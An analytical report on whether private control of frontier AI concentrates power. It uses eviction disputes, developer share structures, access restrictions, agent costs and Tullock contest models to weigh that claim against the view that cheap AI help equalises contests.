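# Concentration of economic and strategic power through private ownership of advanced AI

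## The claim and the terms it uses

The concentration of power through private ownership of advanced AI is a possible process in which the people and firms who control the most capable AI systems use them to win more and more of the lawsuits, deals and political contests that decide who holds wealth and authority. It is one form of power concentration, which means a shift of decision-making power to a much smaller group, whether through wealth, office, force or control of information. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks AI-driven concentration among the world's most pressing problems but calls the scope of the problem highly uncertain. Other writers expect nearly the opposite, because AI makes expert help cheap, which should most benefit people who could never afford it before.

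### A tenant, a landlord and two AI lawyers

Suppose a tenant in Los Angeles falls behind on her rent, and the company that owns her building and several thousand other apartments files to evict her. The company has lawyers and she does not, as is usual. According to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026), nearly 92 percent of landlords in the city's 2023 eviction cases had lawyers, compared with about 14 percent of tenants. She describes her case to a free chatbot, which drafts an answer to the court papers. The company pays for a stronger system that reads its payment records, prepares filings and emails her a settlement offer.

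The tenant and the company are both principals, meaning people or organisations on whose behalf an adviser, lawyer or AI agent acts. The company's system is an AI agent because it takes actions to carry out tasks for the company, such as filing and bargaining, as well as giving advice. The tenant's chatbot only advises, so she has to do the filing herself. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, and the company's agent may run on one.

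Principals do not always honour their agents' commitments. In November 2026 Laura Mack, a tenant in Raleigh, North Carolina, owed $3,934.17 in rent and received an email from her leasing office asking what payment date would suit her. She proposed 30 November, and the office's reply accepted that date. She received an eviction notice on 16 November. According to Sukheja's *Woman evicted from North Carolina home*, the office then told her that its AI assistant had written both emails and had granted the extension by mistake; the landlord's spokesman pointed to a court ruling in the landlord's favour from October, before the emails. Mack has asked a court to reverse the eviction. Landymore (2026), in *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman*, asks whether a landlord that lets an AI system communicate on its behalf may break the agreements the system makes. A landlord that can disown its agent's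 promises while holding the tenant to hers has an advantage that does not depend on the quality of the model.

Relative advantage means being better placed than a rival, which is different from being better off than before. A tenant can become better off while becoming worse placed relative to the landlord. Bisaha (2026) interviewed Brian Pace for *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*. Pace's Los Angeles apartment complex uses a chatbot to answer tenants. When his hallway flooded, he texted a picture and a crew arrived within an hour, which left both him and the landlord better off. When water came through his ceiling, he had to keep trying before he reached a human who could help, and he now thinks he is easier to ignore. Both sides can benefit from a repair, but mostly not from a contested eviction, since only one of them gets the flat. The tenant with the free chatbot is better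 off than she would be with no help, but if the company's system has improved more than hers, her chances at trial may still have fallen.

### Ownership, control and access

In this report, ownership of an AI system means holding shares in its developer, control means deciding what the system does, and access means being allowed to use it. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds a developer's stock owns a small part of that developer, but she has no say over its models and may never have used one. A salaried executive who decides how a model behaves and which customers get it has control, with or without shares. A person with a free account has only access.

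The property company falls in between, because it can instruct its agent but the developer can change the model the agent runs on. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) observes that customers who reach a model through its developer's servers avoid the cost of running it but may have little control over updates. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run and control their own copy. Computing power and engineering skill then become the scarce inputs, and richer users have more of both. The paper concludes that neither arrangement is inherently fairer.

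Arguments about AI and power often confuse owning a system, controlling it and having access to it. Neither millions of small shareholders nor millions of free accounts spread control. Narrow ownership need not hurt a tenant's case against a landlord if the owners sell both sides the same system at a price both can pay.

### Economic and strategic power

Economic power is control of income and assets, such as the property company's buildings and the rent they bring in. Strategic power is the ability to foresee, plan and get one's way despite opposition. The company uses it when it predicts which tenants will fight, settles with them and takes the rest to court. People with little money can also have strategic power. WHYY's *Philly tenants are fighting to limit AI in property management. Here's why* describes housing advocates in Philadelphia, including members of a tenants' union, who are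 working with city council members on legislation to restrict landlords' use of AI.

Economic and strategic power each help to obtain the other, but money has always bought talent imperfectly. A brilliant mathematician will not spend her life checking dull code, whatever the salary. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series on what happens when AI can replace human labour, argues that an AI system of the same ability would do this work, and that the power of money to buy real-world results would then rise dramatically. If that is right, the same economic power would yield much more strategic power than it does today. The argument assumes AI that can replace skilled people, and AI that only assists them would support a weaker version.

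### The four steps

The claim that private AI ownership will concentrate power breaks down into four steps:

1. A few people control the best AI systems.
2. Better AI advice wins more contests.
3. The winnings compound into larger fortunes.
4. Those fortunes weaken the institutions that would otherwise check them.

Step 1 holds only if whoever controls the best systems withholds them, reserves them for favoured customers or prices them out of most people's reach, and what everyone else can get stays noticeably worse for long enough to matter. A concentrated industry isn't enough, because a handful of firms could build every frontier model and still sell all of them to everyone on equal terms. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public, and thinks access could narrow much further if capabilities become more dangerous or competition weakens.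 It also says that the number of frontier companies might grow and that competition might keep giving ordinary people access to smarter models, which could make the step fail.

Whether better advice wins (step 2) depends on how much advice can change the outcome. A tenant who owes the rent and has no legal defence loses with any adviser. Bouzekrai (2026), in *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk*, a law student's account of a housing clinic in England, describes a client who arrived with nine legal grounds, apparently assembled with AI. Only one, a claim over her deposit, was still feasible. A better adviser would have told her so sooner but could not have made the other eight feasible. Step 2 also requires the difference between good advice and the best advice to matter, because a difference only between some advice and none would not help the owners of frontier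 models in particular. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that the weaker agent predictably loses when AI agents negotiate with each other, but leaves open whether this is more troubling than existing inequalities.

Winnings compound only if they are large relative to what the winner already had and improve the odds of winning again. A small edge is enough if it lasts. A fortune that grows at 7 percent a year multiplies about 7.6 times in thirty years, and one that grows at 10 percent multiplies about 17 times. But the extra three points disappear when rivals can buy the same adviser a year later, and taxes can shrink what remains. Fortunes could also grow without step 2, because automation may raise the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers, even if no owner wins an extra lawsuit.

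In the last step, money must turn into influence over courts, regulators, legislatures or the press faster than those bodies adapt. 80,000 Hours describes several routes, including seizing institutions, bypassing them and making it harder for the public to see what is going on. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever* argues that as human work loses its leverage, the powerful have less reason to care about other people's interests, and their power becomes more effective and harder to dislodge. But 80,000 Hours concedes that today's power-holders, who in a democracy include voters and the media, will fight to keep their power as long as they can tell they are losing it.

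The full claim is more demanding than it sounds because all four steps must hold. For illustration, if each step had a 70 percent chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance of all four holding would be about 24 percent. This calculation leaves out two reasons for greater concern. Steps 1 and 2 alone would be bad enough for a tenant who loses a home she would otherwise have kept. The steps can also reinforce each other, because a larger fortune buys a better system, so step 3 could eventually make step 1 true even where it is false today.

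### Agentic inequality

Matthew Sharp, Omer Bilgin, Iason Gabriel (of Google DeepMind) and Lewis Hammond offer the most developed vocabulary for the gap between the tenant's system and the company's. They use "agentic inequality" to mean the differences in power and outcomes that may follow when people differ in the availability, quality or quantity of the AI agents they can use.

Availability has two parts. An agent is structurally available if someone offers it, the law permits it and the infrastructure to run it exists. It is accessible if a particular person can afford it, understand its language and work out how to use it. Sharp and colleagues add that someone with access to a model still needs surrounding software, connections to other systems and some expertise to set up a working agent. The Los Angeles tenant can open a chatbot in seconds, but nobody may offer her an agent that files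 with the court. WHYY reports that the property managers adopting AI in Philadelphia are mostly the larger ones.

An agent's quality consists of its core intelligence (knowledge, reasoning and planning), speed, reliability, ability to use outside tools, and disposition, meaning behavioural tendencies such as aggressiveness, which can help in a negotiation and hurt in customer service. These traits can vary independently. Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, because core intelligence determines whether an agent can do complex work and tool use determines whether it can act or only advise. Falling prices may therefore not remove the inequality. Even if the tenant and the company ran the same model, the company's agent would read the payment ledger, while the tenant's would have only what she remembered to type in.

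Quantity matters because many agents can try several approaches to a task at once. A group of weaker agents sometimes outperforms a single stronger one, particularly when its members have different models, instructions or tools. Returns fall sharply when the agents are nearly identical, because they soon duplicate each other's work. Having more agents therefore seems to favour a principal with many separate things to do. A landlord with four hundred tenants in arrears can keep a hundred agents busy, while a tenant with only her own case would have little left for a fifth agent to find.

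None of this determines the outcome by itself. Users also differ in how well they direct an agent and check its work. People with few alternatives are likely to rely on their agents most, which leaves them most exposed when an agent makes a mistake or the service goes down. Sharp and colleagues treat this dependence as magnifying the other gaps rather than as a separate dimension.

They give two reasons for thinking that unequal access to agents differs from earlier technology gaps, such as the divide between people with and without internet access. The first is delegation at scale. A person with a better computer still does the work, whereas a person with many agents is closer to someone directing a workforce. The second is direct competition. Agents may negotiate, bid and plan against each other, so that contests between people become contests between their agents, at machine speed. Neither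 is wholly new, since large companies have always directed workforces and trading algorithms have competed with each other for decades. The difference is one of degree, though possibly a very large one, because agents would change the cost of a workforce and the range of disputes in which machines compete, including disputes as small as one month's rent.

### The equalising hypothesis

The opposite hypothesis, which rests on diminishing returns, is that cheap expert help most benefits people who never had any. A tenant with no lawyer gains far more from an AI adviser than a landlord who already employs a lawyer, even if the tenant's adviser is worse. Los Angeles eviction cases show where the gain could come from. Stanford University reports that more than half of the tenants in the 2023 cases filed no answer, and that about a third of cases ended in default judgment, a ruling against a party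 who has not responded. Those defaults had little to do with the skill of the landlord's lawyer, and a mediocre answer filed on time would have averted many of them.

Cheap help from AI also makes small disputes worth contesting. A London tenant named David used AI to help contest a rent rise of £17.92 a month, about £215 a year, which is far too little to justify hiring a lawyer. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the tribunal rejected the increase and cut his existing rent by about $279 a month. In Long Beach, California, Lynn White lost an eviction case with a court-appointed attorney, then represented herself on appeal with the help of ChatGPT and Perplexity and had the eviction overturned, Marcus reports in The Independent. These stories reached the news because the tenants won, so they show that such wins are possible but not how common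 they are.

The hypothesis holds in general only if lack of expertise was what held people back. Malik (2026), in *An AI chatbot can explain your rights*, doubts that it always is. A chatbot cannot make a landlord negotiate or an employer pay, and a tenant who knows her eviction is unlawful may still have no institution that will enforce the law. David's case partly supports her view, since he won under a new statute. Wilkins notes that under the old rules, a challenge could have ended with the tribunal approving a higher rent. Malik also cites a study of 77 conversations between people and chatbots about legal problems, conducted by the British organisation JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, which could not establish whether the conversations helped to resolve the disputes.

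The cheap version also has to be good enough. WUSF's *This AI chatbot helps renters know their rights* (2026) describes a free assistant in Florida for renters who do not qualify for legal aid but cannot afford an attorney. The staff member who oversees its training compares it to a first-year law student. That is much better than no help, but it may not be much against an experienced solicitor, and Bouzekrai argues that AI has so far given tenants legal information while landlords keep the legal strategy.

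The two hypotheses can both be true, because they concern different gaps. Cheap advisers could bring the tenant much closer to her landlord while the people who control frontier models gain a larger advantage over both. Sharp and colleagues expect a similar outcome, in which basic systems are widely available but inequality persists in the most valuable uses. How much that inequality matters depends on whether the returns to better advice level off. If a decent adviser secures most of what any adviser could, the owners of the best systems gain little by keeping them to themselves. But where success depends on being better than an opponent, a small lead could be worth a great deal, however good everyone's advice becomes.

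## Who owns the leading AI systems and who can use them

Whether anyone has a lead worth exploiting depends on who controls the best systems and who else can use them. The best-known American developers of frontier models are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed Elon Musk's xAI. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. At the other four companies, a total of eleven founders hold most of the ordinary shareholder votes. So part of step 1, that a few people control the best systems, is already close to true. It is much less clear that everyone else has to use noticeably worse ones.

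### Founders' votes

A share usually carries a claim on the company's profits and a vote on who sits on its board. Founders who want to raise money without giving up control can issue classes of shares with different numbers of votes. If their own shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one, founders can outvote everyone else while owning only about 9.1 percent of the company.

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both have a class of shares with ten votes each. According to the companies' 2025 proxy statements to shareholders, Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of Meta's votes while owning less than 15 percent of the company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes.

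SpaceX first sold shares to the public on 12 June 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO). It raised $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, and Musk kept about 82.4 percent of the votes (Avcioglu, 2026, *SpaceX shares jump over 11% in Nasdaq debut after record $75B IPO*). Under the terms in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that SpaceX filed with American regulators before the sale, Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, elect a majority of the directors by themselves. Musk could therefore lose his majority of the total vote and still choose most of the board, as long as he kept most of the Class B votes.

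Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* also describes provisions that could limit shareholders' influence over board elections and force some legal claims into arbitration. A SpaceX shareholder who disliked what Musk did with Grok, the company's AI model, could do little except sell their shares.

An owner with a secure majority can put one business's profits into another for years, even if the other shareholders would rather have the money. At SpaceX, capital spending on AI rose from $5.6 billion in 2024 to $12.7 billion in 2025. Reuters reports that the satellite internet service Starlink, which made an operating profit of $4.42 billion in 2025, is subsidising much of the company's investment.

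### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering sold about $93.5 billion of shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

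| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders, executives | Yes | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
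| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6 percent of the vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together with the Class F share, these give the seven about 61 percent of the general vote, though they hold roughly 1.67 billion shares in total, about an eighth of the company.

The founders hold 61 percent of the general vote, but Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this vote elects only three of the seven directors, while the trust elects the other four. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when the company issued its final prospectus. Trustees must have no financial stake in the company, so they have less reason than investors to favour profit. However, only existing trustees choose new ones, by majority vote, and a trustee's one-year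 term can be renewed without limit.

The trust's independence in a serious dispute is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust with the employees' support. He expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The trust must also notify the board's nominating committee of new trustees in advance. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is putting Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee, using an exemption from Nasdaq's usual rule that such committees be independent.

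Anthropic defends these arrangements by arguing that investors might press a company to put profit ahead of safety, and that founders and trustees who cannot be voted out are free to refuse. This argument is reasonable if one trusts the founders and trustees, but the arrangements also remove a check on them if they turn out to be wrong, or change. The founders' extra votes can expire. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if the company that holds the Class F share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that.

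### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In October 2025 it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control through its right to appoint and remove the business's directors. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the business as still "technically" under nonprofit control.

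Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI immediately after the reorganisation, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. In March 2026 OpenAI raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which gave the new investors about 14 percent of the company. If Microsoft bought none of those shares, its stake fell to about 23 percent. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because OpenAI submitted its IPO papers confidentially in June 2026 and had not set a date for the listing. SmartAsset cites reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, thinks a listing before 2027 is unlikely.

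Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its filing, Altman published a post arguing that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments. A stock-market listing alone would do little to achieve this. Anthropic and SpaceX both sold shares to the public on terms that left control with the people who already had it.

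### Investors who own much and vote little

Anthropic's two largest outside owners, Amazon and Google, are also its competitors. After the IPO, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, all in nonvoting shares, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, the two stakes were worth more than $300 billion. Google's stake includes about $10 billion of a $26 billion private sale to seven technology companies, held alongside the IPO. If Amazon or Google sells shares to an unconnected buyer, the shares generally gain votes, but these count toward the 49.9 percent of votes that the founders can outvote.

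Contracts may give these companies more influence than their shares do. Lichtenberg lists the commitments in Anthropic's prospectus:

- Anthropic must spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power.
- About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 percent in 2023.
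- The marketplaces let the cloud companies see some of Anthropic's prices and commercial terms.
- Anthropic warns that its suppliers may put their own computing needs, or those of rival developers in which they have invested, ahead of Anthropic's.

Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month for three years, or $45 billion. The contract gives Musk no votes in Anthropic, but he controls a company that supplies part of the computing power Anthropic needs to serve its customers. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' AI investments as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

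These arrangements could concentrate power, because a supplier that owns part of a developer, sells the developer's models and competes with it might steer the whole industry. They could also divide it, because several large companies that depend on each other can each obstruct the rest. Zinner cautions that contractual rights alone do not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

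Ownership records show who could win a vote, but not who has used that position or for what. Financial Express reports that each founder has one vote on how to cast Anthropic's Class F share. If a simple majority decides, four of the seven founders could direct 50.1 percent of the general vote, but investors cannot learn from the filing whether any four would ever side against the other three. A share register also would not show whether an executive had used an unreleased model to plan a lobbying campaign or had given a friendly company early access.

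Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* notes that the prospectus gives an incomplete list of owners because it does not individually name investors who hold less than 5 percent and are not selling. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, such a stake could be worth almost $75 billion. The figures for venture investors such as ICONIQ Capital, whose stake was reportedly worth about $17 billion, come from news reports rather than the filing.

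### How unevenly households hold shares

Public listings let ordinary people share in the profits of AI companies, but most people own little stock. The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts estimate that in 2025 the richest 10 percent of American households held close to 90 percent of household-owned company shares and mutual funds. The richest 1 percent held about half, and the poorer half of households held about 1 percent. These figures leave out pension entitlements, so they understate the exposure of people whose pension funds hold stock in AI developers.

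Suppose AI companies' shares rise in value by $100 billion and American households hold them in the same proportions as they hold other shares. The poorer half of households, about 66 million, would gain roughly $1 billion in total, or $15 per household. The richest 1 percent would gain about $38,000 per household. The actual split could be more or less uneven, because foreigners, companies and founders own much of the stock. Each of Anthropic's founders held shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

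Uneven shareholding does not by itself limit who can use AI. It matters more for step 3, which concerns whether AI profits add to fortunes that are already large.

### From free accounts to restricted release

Most people use AI models through a free account, which usually limits their use of the best model or gives them a weaker one. Subscriptions raise the limits, and in 2025 OpenAI charged $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus and $200 for ChatGPT Pro. Businesses building agents generally pay by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, and the largest customers negotiate their own contracts. A tenant in a dispute with a property company can be using the same model as the company but on a lower tier, and run out of messages while preparing her case.

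Some capabilities are not for sale to most customers at any price. In 2026 three developers restricted access in different ways:

- Anthropic made Claude Mythos available only to selected organisations.
- OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra widely but kept its full cyber capabilities for a small group.
- Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at first.

The safety case for restricting access is clearest for cyber capabilities. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or a thief exploit it. Giving defenders the model first allows them time to make repairs, whereas an open release would give attackers access at the same time.

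The restrictions differ in how much they could shift power. Withholding Astra's full cyber capabilities need not make the public version any worse at drafting a contract or planning a negotiation. When a developer reserves a whole model for selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos, those organisations also get its capabilities in law, finance and strategy. A developer looking for trustworthy users with important software to protect will tend to choose large, established organisations, and is unlikely to consider a group such as a tenants' union. A restriction adopted for good safety reasons could therefore still give an advantage to those who are already powerful. Whether it does depends on how long the restriction lasts and whether the chosen organisations may use the model for anything besides security.

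The developer is always the first user. Its staff have to run a model to test it, and they may find work for it long before customers can buy it. 80,000 Hours observes that companies already deploy some models without releasing them, which suggests that this use goes beyond testing. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to use their models internally. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company claims it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Early use could give a developer a lead, and it means the developer has had a model for longer than the public has.

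A shortage of computing power can narrow access even without a deliberate restriction. A developer short of chips has to choose between slowing down free accounts, turning away new business and delaying its own research. Free users have no contract guaranteeing them service, so they seem likely to lose out first.

### The price of one agent and of a thousand

The cost of an AI agent depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes. It usually reads much more than it writes because it rereads its instructions, documents and earlier steps before each action. For a rough estimate, suppose that an agent reads 1 million tokens and writes 50,000 in each hour of work. In November 2025, Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model on general sale, was $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, an hour's work costs $5 for reading and $1.25 for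 writing, or $6.25 in total.

| Working time in a month | One agent | A thousand agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office hours (176 hours) | $1,100 | $1.1 million |
| Without a break (720 hours) | $4,500 | $4.5 million |

Actual bills could be several times higher or lower. Developers often give large discounts on text that the model has recently processed, and these discounts would cut most of the cost here. A harder task could use many more tokens.

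These prices would not keep many people from using an agent on a single dispute. If an agent takes two hours to prepare an answer to an eviction, the work costs $12.50, far less than the $3,934.17 in rent that Laura Mack owed in Raleigh. If the landlord had four hundred tenants in arrears, it would pay the same price per case, or $5,000 for 800 hours of work.

The rich have an advantage in contests where it helps to put a thousand AI agents on the same problem. Anthropic's seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the IPO at $83 a share, for about $280 million before fees and taxes. One founder's proceeds would pay for a thousand agents working without a break for more than five years. It is unclear whether the thousandth agent would add anything. The results achieved by paid lawyers and lobbyists give some evidence on whether returns keep rising with wealth.

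### How fast everyone else catches up

The best evidence against step 1 is how quickly frontier capabilities become common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. Once an open-weight model matches a frontier model, that frontier model's developer can no longer keep that level of ability to itself. Companies can compete to run the open model for customers, which should push its price towards the cost of the computing.

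The estimated lag is an average on tests and may not hold for every kind of work. For example, an open-weight model may match a frontier model's score but be less reliable when working on a long lawsuit. The estimate also cannot include models that only their developers have been able to test. If a developer used a model internally for three months before release, and open-weight models matched it four months after release, the developer's real lead would be seven months.

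Prices have also fallen quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. This is why a free chatbot can now do things that were expensive or impossible a few years ago. But the price of completing a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price of each one. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a newer model uses ten times as many to work through a problem, the bill stays the same. How far the price per completed task has fallen is therefore disputed, and the answer depends on whether the comparison holds quality constant or lets it rise. Even when last year's best model is nearly free, a tenant who relies on it in a dispute with a landlord who can pay for this year's is at a disadvantage that depends on how much better the newer model is.

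Basic access to AI has spread widely. Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population. That is very hard to reconcile with the idea that only a few rich people have AI. But the figure doesn't distinguish between someone who asks for a recipe once a week and someone who prepares a court case, or show which model either of them used. Adoption by firms is hard to measure for similar reasons.

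On balance, the evidence supports a weaker version of step 1. A few people control the leading developers, and they can and sometimes do decide who gets a new capability first. But for most capabilities, competition seems to have limited exclusive use to months.

### Whether a few months matter

As long as the best open-weight systems lag the newest ones by four months, a tenant who always uses the best open-weight system will stay about four months behind a landlord who always buys the newest, because newer systems keep coming out. Her disadvantage is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. If models start to improve twice as fast and the lag stays at four months, she falls twice as far behind.

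This lead would hardly matter in many lawsuits. A tenant who needs to file an answer on time can do it with a model that is four months old, or probably much older. A large commercial case can last for years, so the side with the weaker system will get today's best model well before the end and can use it to look for mistakes in what both sides have done. But that side cannot take back a settlement it has signed or an admission it has made, so the lead matters most when a case depends on an early, irreversible decision.

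Late access to a model is a greater disadvantage in financial trading. Suppose one fund has a model that can spot mispriced bonds, and its competitors will have to wait four months for an equally good one. The fund can trade on that ability every day until they catch up. The opportunity then shrinks because everyone is looking for the same mispricings, but the fund keeps its profits. It can also spend some of them on early access to the next model, if anyone is selling it.

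An election has a fixed date and usually one winner. If a party gets a much better campaign adviser in July and its opponents can't get an equivalent until November, it has the advantage throughout the autumn campaign. This wouldn't change the result if better advice didn't move enough votes, or if the race wasn't close. If it did, the losing party would get an equivalent adviser just after the election and wait years for another chance to use it.

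## When better advice changes who wins a contest

How much a lead in AI is worth depends partly on what people use the AI's advice for. A better diagnosis creates value, since it can save a patient's life without making anyone else ill. A better litigator mostly moves value from one party to another. If she wins her client an extra $1 million, the opponent has to pay it. Step 2 of the claim, that better advice wins more contests, is about advice that moves value.

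Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, contrast ordinary production, in which people combine their inputs cooperatively, with lawsuits, elections and lobbying campaigns. In these contests, the inputs come from opponents, and each side's work partly cancels the other's.

A lot of advice both creates value and moves it from one party to another. A lawyer who spots an ambiguous clause before anyone signs the contract may save both parties a dispute. A negotiator may create value by discovering that a tenant would accept a late repair in return for lower rent, then move value by arguing over how much lower. The distinction matters most when everyone's advice improves. More patients recover if they all get better doctors, but a lawsuit still has a loser even when both sides have better lawyers.

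### The Tullock contest

Economists often model such contests with a formula that goes back to Gordon Tullock's work in 1980. One side's chance of winning is:

(ax)^r / ((ax)^r + (by)^r)

Here x and y are the two sides' efforts, a and b are the quality of their advice, and r is how strongly differences in effort and quality affect who wins. In *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024), r is the elasticity of effort, so if a side works 1 percent harder, its strength in the contest rises by r percent. At r = 1, the contest is like a raffle in which effort earns tickets and better advice earns more tickets for the same effort. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) calls the other extreme a perfectly discriminating contest, in which the side with the highest effort is certain to win.

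Suppose two companies are fighting over $10 million, the winner takes all of it, and both put in the same effort. The table gives the first company's expected award, which is its chance of winning times $10 million.

| First company's advice | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As good as its rival's | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Twice as effective | $5.86 million | $6.67 million | $8 million |
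| Four times as effective | $6.67 million | $8 million | $9.41 million |
| Twice as effective, after the rival matches it | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |

Only the ratio of a to b affects these figures. If both companies' advice becomes a hundred times better, each still expects $5 million. If a tenant's chatbot doubles in quality while her landlord's system triples, her chance of winning falls from 50 to 40 percent at r = 1.

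This result depends partly on the choice of formula. Skaperdas and Vaidya also derive a version in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' inputs rather than their ratio. In that version, multiplying both sides' strength by the same factor widens the difference and helps whoever was already ahead. Better advice for everyone doesn't help the weaker side catch up in either version.

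### What the two sides spend

The example so far holds effort equal, but real litigants choose how much to spend. If their stakes and costs are equal, the formula implies that they spend the same amount even when one has better advice. At r = 1 and with equal advice, each company spends $2.5 million, so together they spend half of the disputed sum. If the first company's advice becomes twice as effective, each spends about $2.2 million. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) presents a model with a term for swimmers drafting behind one another. In its closed-form solution, both sides also exert equal effort, and that effort is highest when they are evenly matched.

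Matched upgrades can therefore waste money. At first, each company expects to keep $2.5 million after legal costs. If only one upgrades, it expects $4.44 million and its rival expects $1.11 million, before counting the price of the upgrade. If the upgrade costs $1 million, the first company profits by buying it, because it gains $1.94 million. The rival then profits by matching it, because it recovers $1.39 million. Once both have upgraded, the odds are even again. Each company is $1 million poorer than if neither had upgraded, and the seller, which had no stake in the dispute, has collected $2 million.

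Something similar is already happening between websites and AI agents. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, websites keep building new ways to block agents and developers keep finding ways around them, which wastes "a non-trivial amount of societal value".

When quality has more effect on the outcome, the weaker side may not fight at all. At r = 2, a company facing advice twice as effective as its own would have to spend $3.2 million for an expected award of $2 million. It would do better to give up or accept a poor settlement, so the $8 million in the table understates what the better-advised company can get. More generally, when the stronger side in a Tullock contest works harder, the weaker side gets less from its own extra effort. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) shows that this discouragement follows from the form of the equation, whatever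 value r takes. The model therefore assumes this effect and is not evidence that real litigants are discouraged in this way.

Unequal stakes also matter, because in the model each side spends in proportion to what it stands to gain. If a ruling on a standard lease would affect ten of a landlord's tenancies but only one of the tenant's, the landlord spends ten times as much and wins about 91 percent of the time at r = 1, even though both use the same AI system. The legal scholar Marc Galanter described a similar advantage for repeat litigants long before AI agents existed.

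Limits on quality and limits on quantity therefore have different effects. A rule that both sides must use the same model would make a equal to b but would not reduce the landlord's tenfold effort. A rule that the landlord may put in at most twice the tenant's effort would cut its chance of winning from 91 to 67 percent. If both sides already spend the same and differ only in the quality of their advice, an equal cap on spending saves money without changing the odds.

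Rules can also favour the weaker side directly. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies two players with unequal costs who compete on several issues at once. If the prize may depend on who the players are, the rule that produces the most total effort gives the weaker player a head start, though the best head start is sometimes zero. If the prize may depend only on how many issues each player wins, the best rule splits it unless one player wins by a large enough margin. Both rules suit organisers who want maximum effort, such as the sponsor of a research competition. A court usually wants to limit effort, and would have to weigh fairer odds against the extra legal fees.

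### When better advice stops helping

In the Tullock formula, a large enough advantage in advice brings the chance of winning arbitrarily close to 100 percent. This is clearly wrong for a tenant who owes the rent and has no defence. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, correct this by giving each side's case a fixed strength, the share of its arguments that the opponent cannot turn against it. A side's chance of winning cannot exceed that strength, however much it spends.

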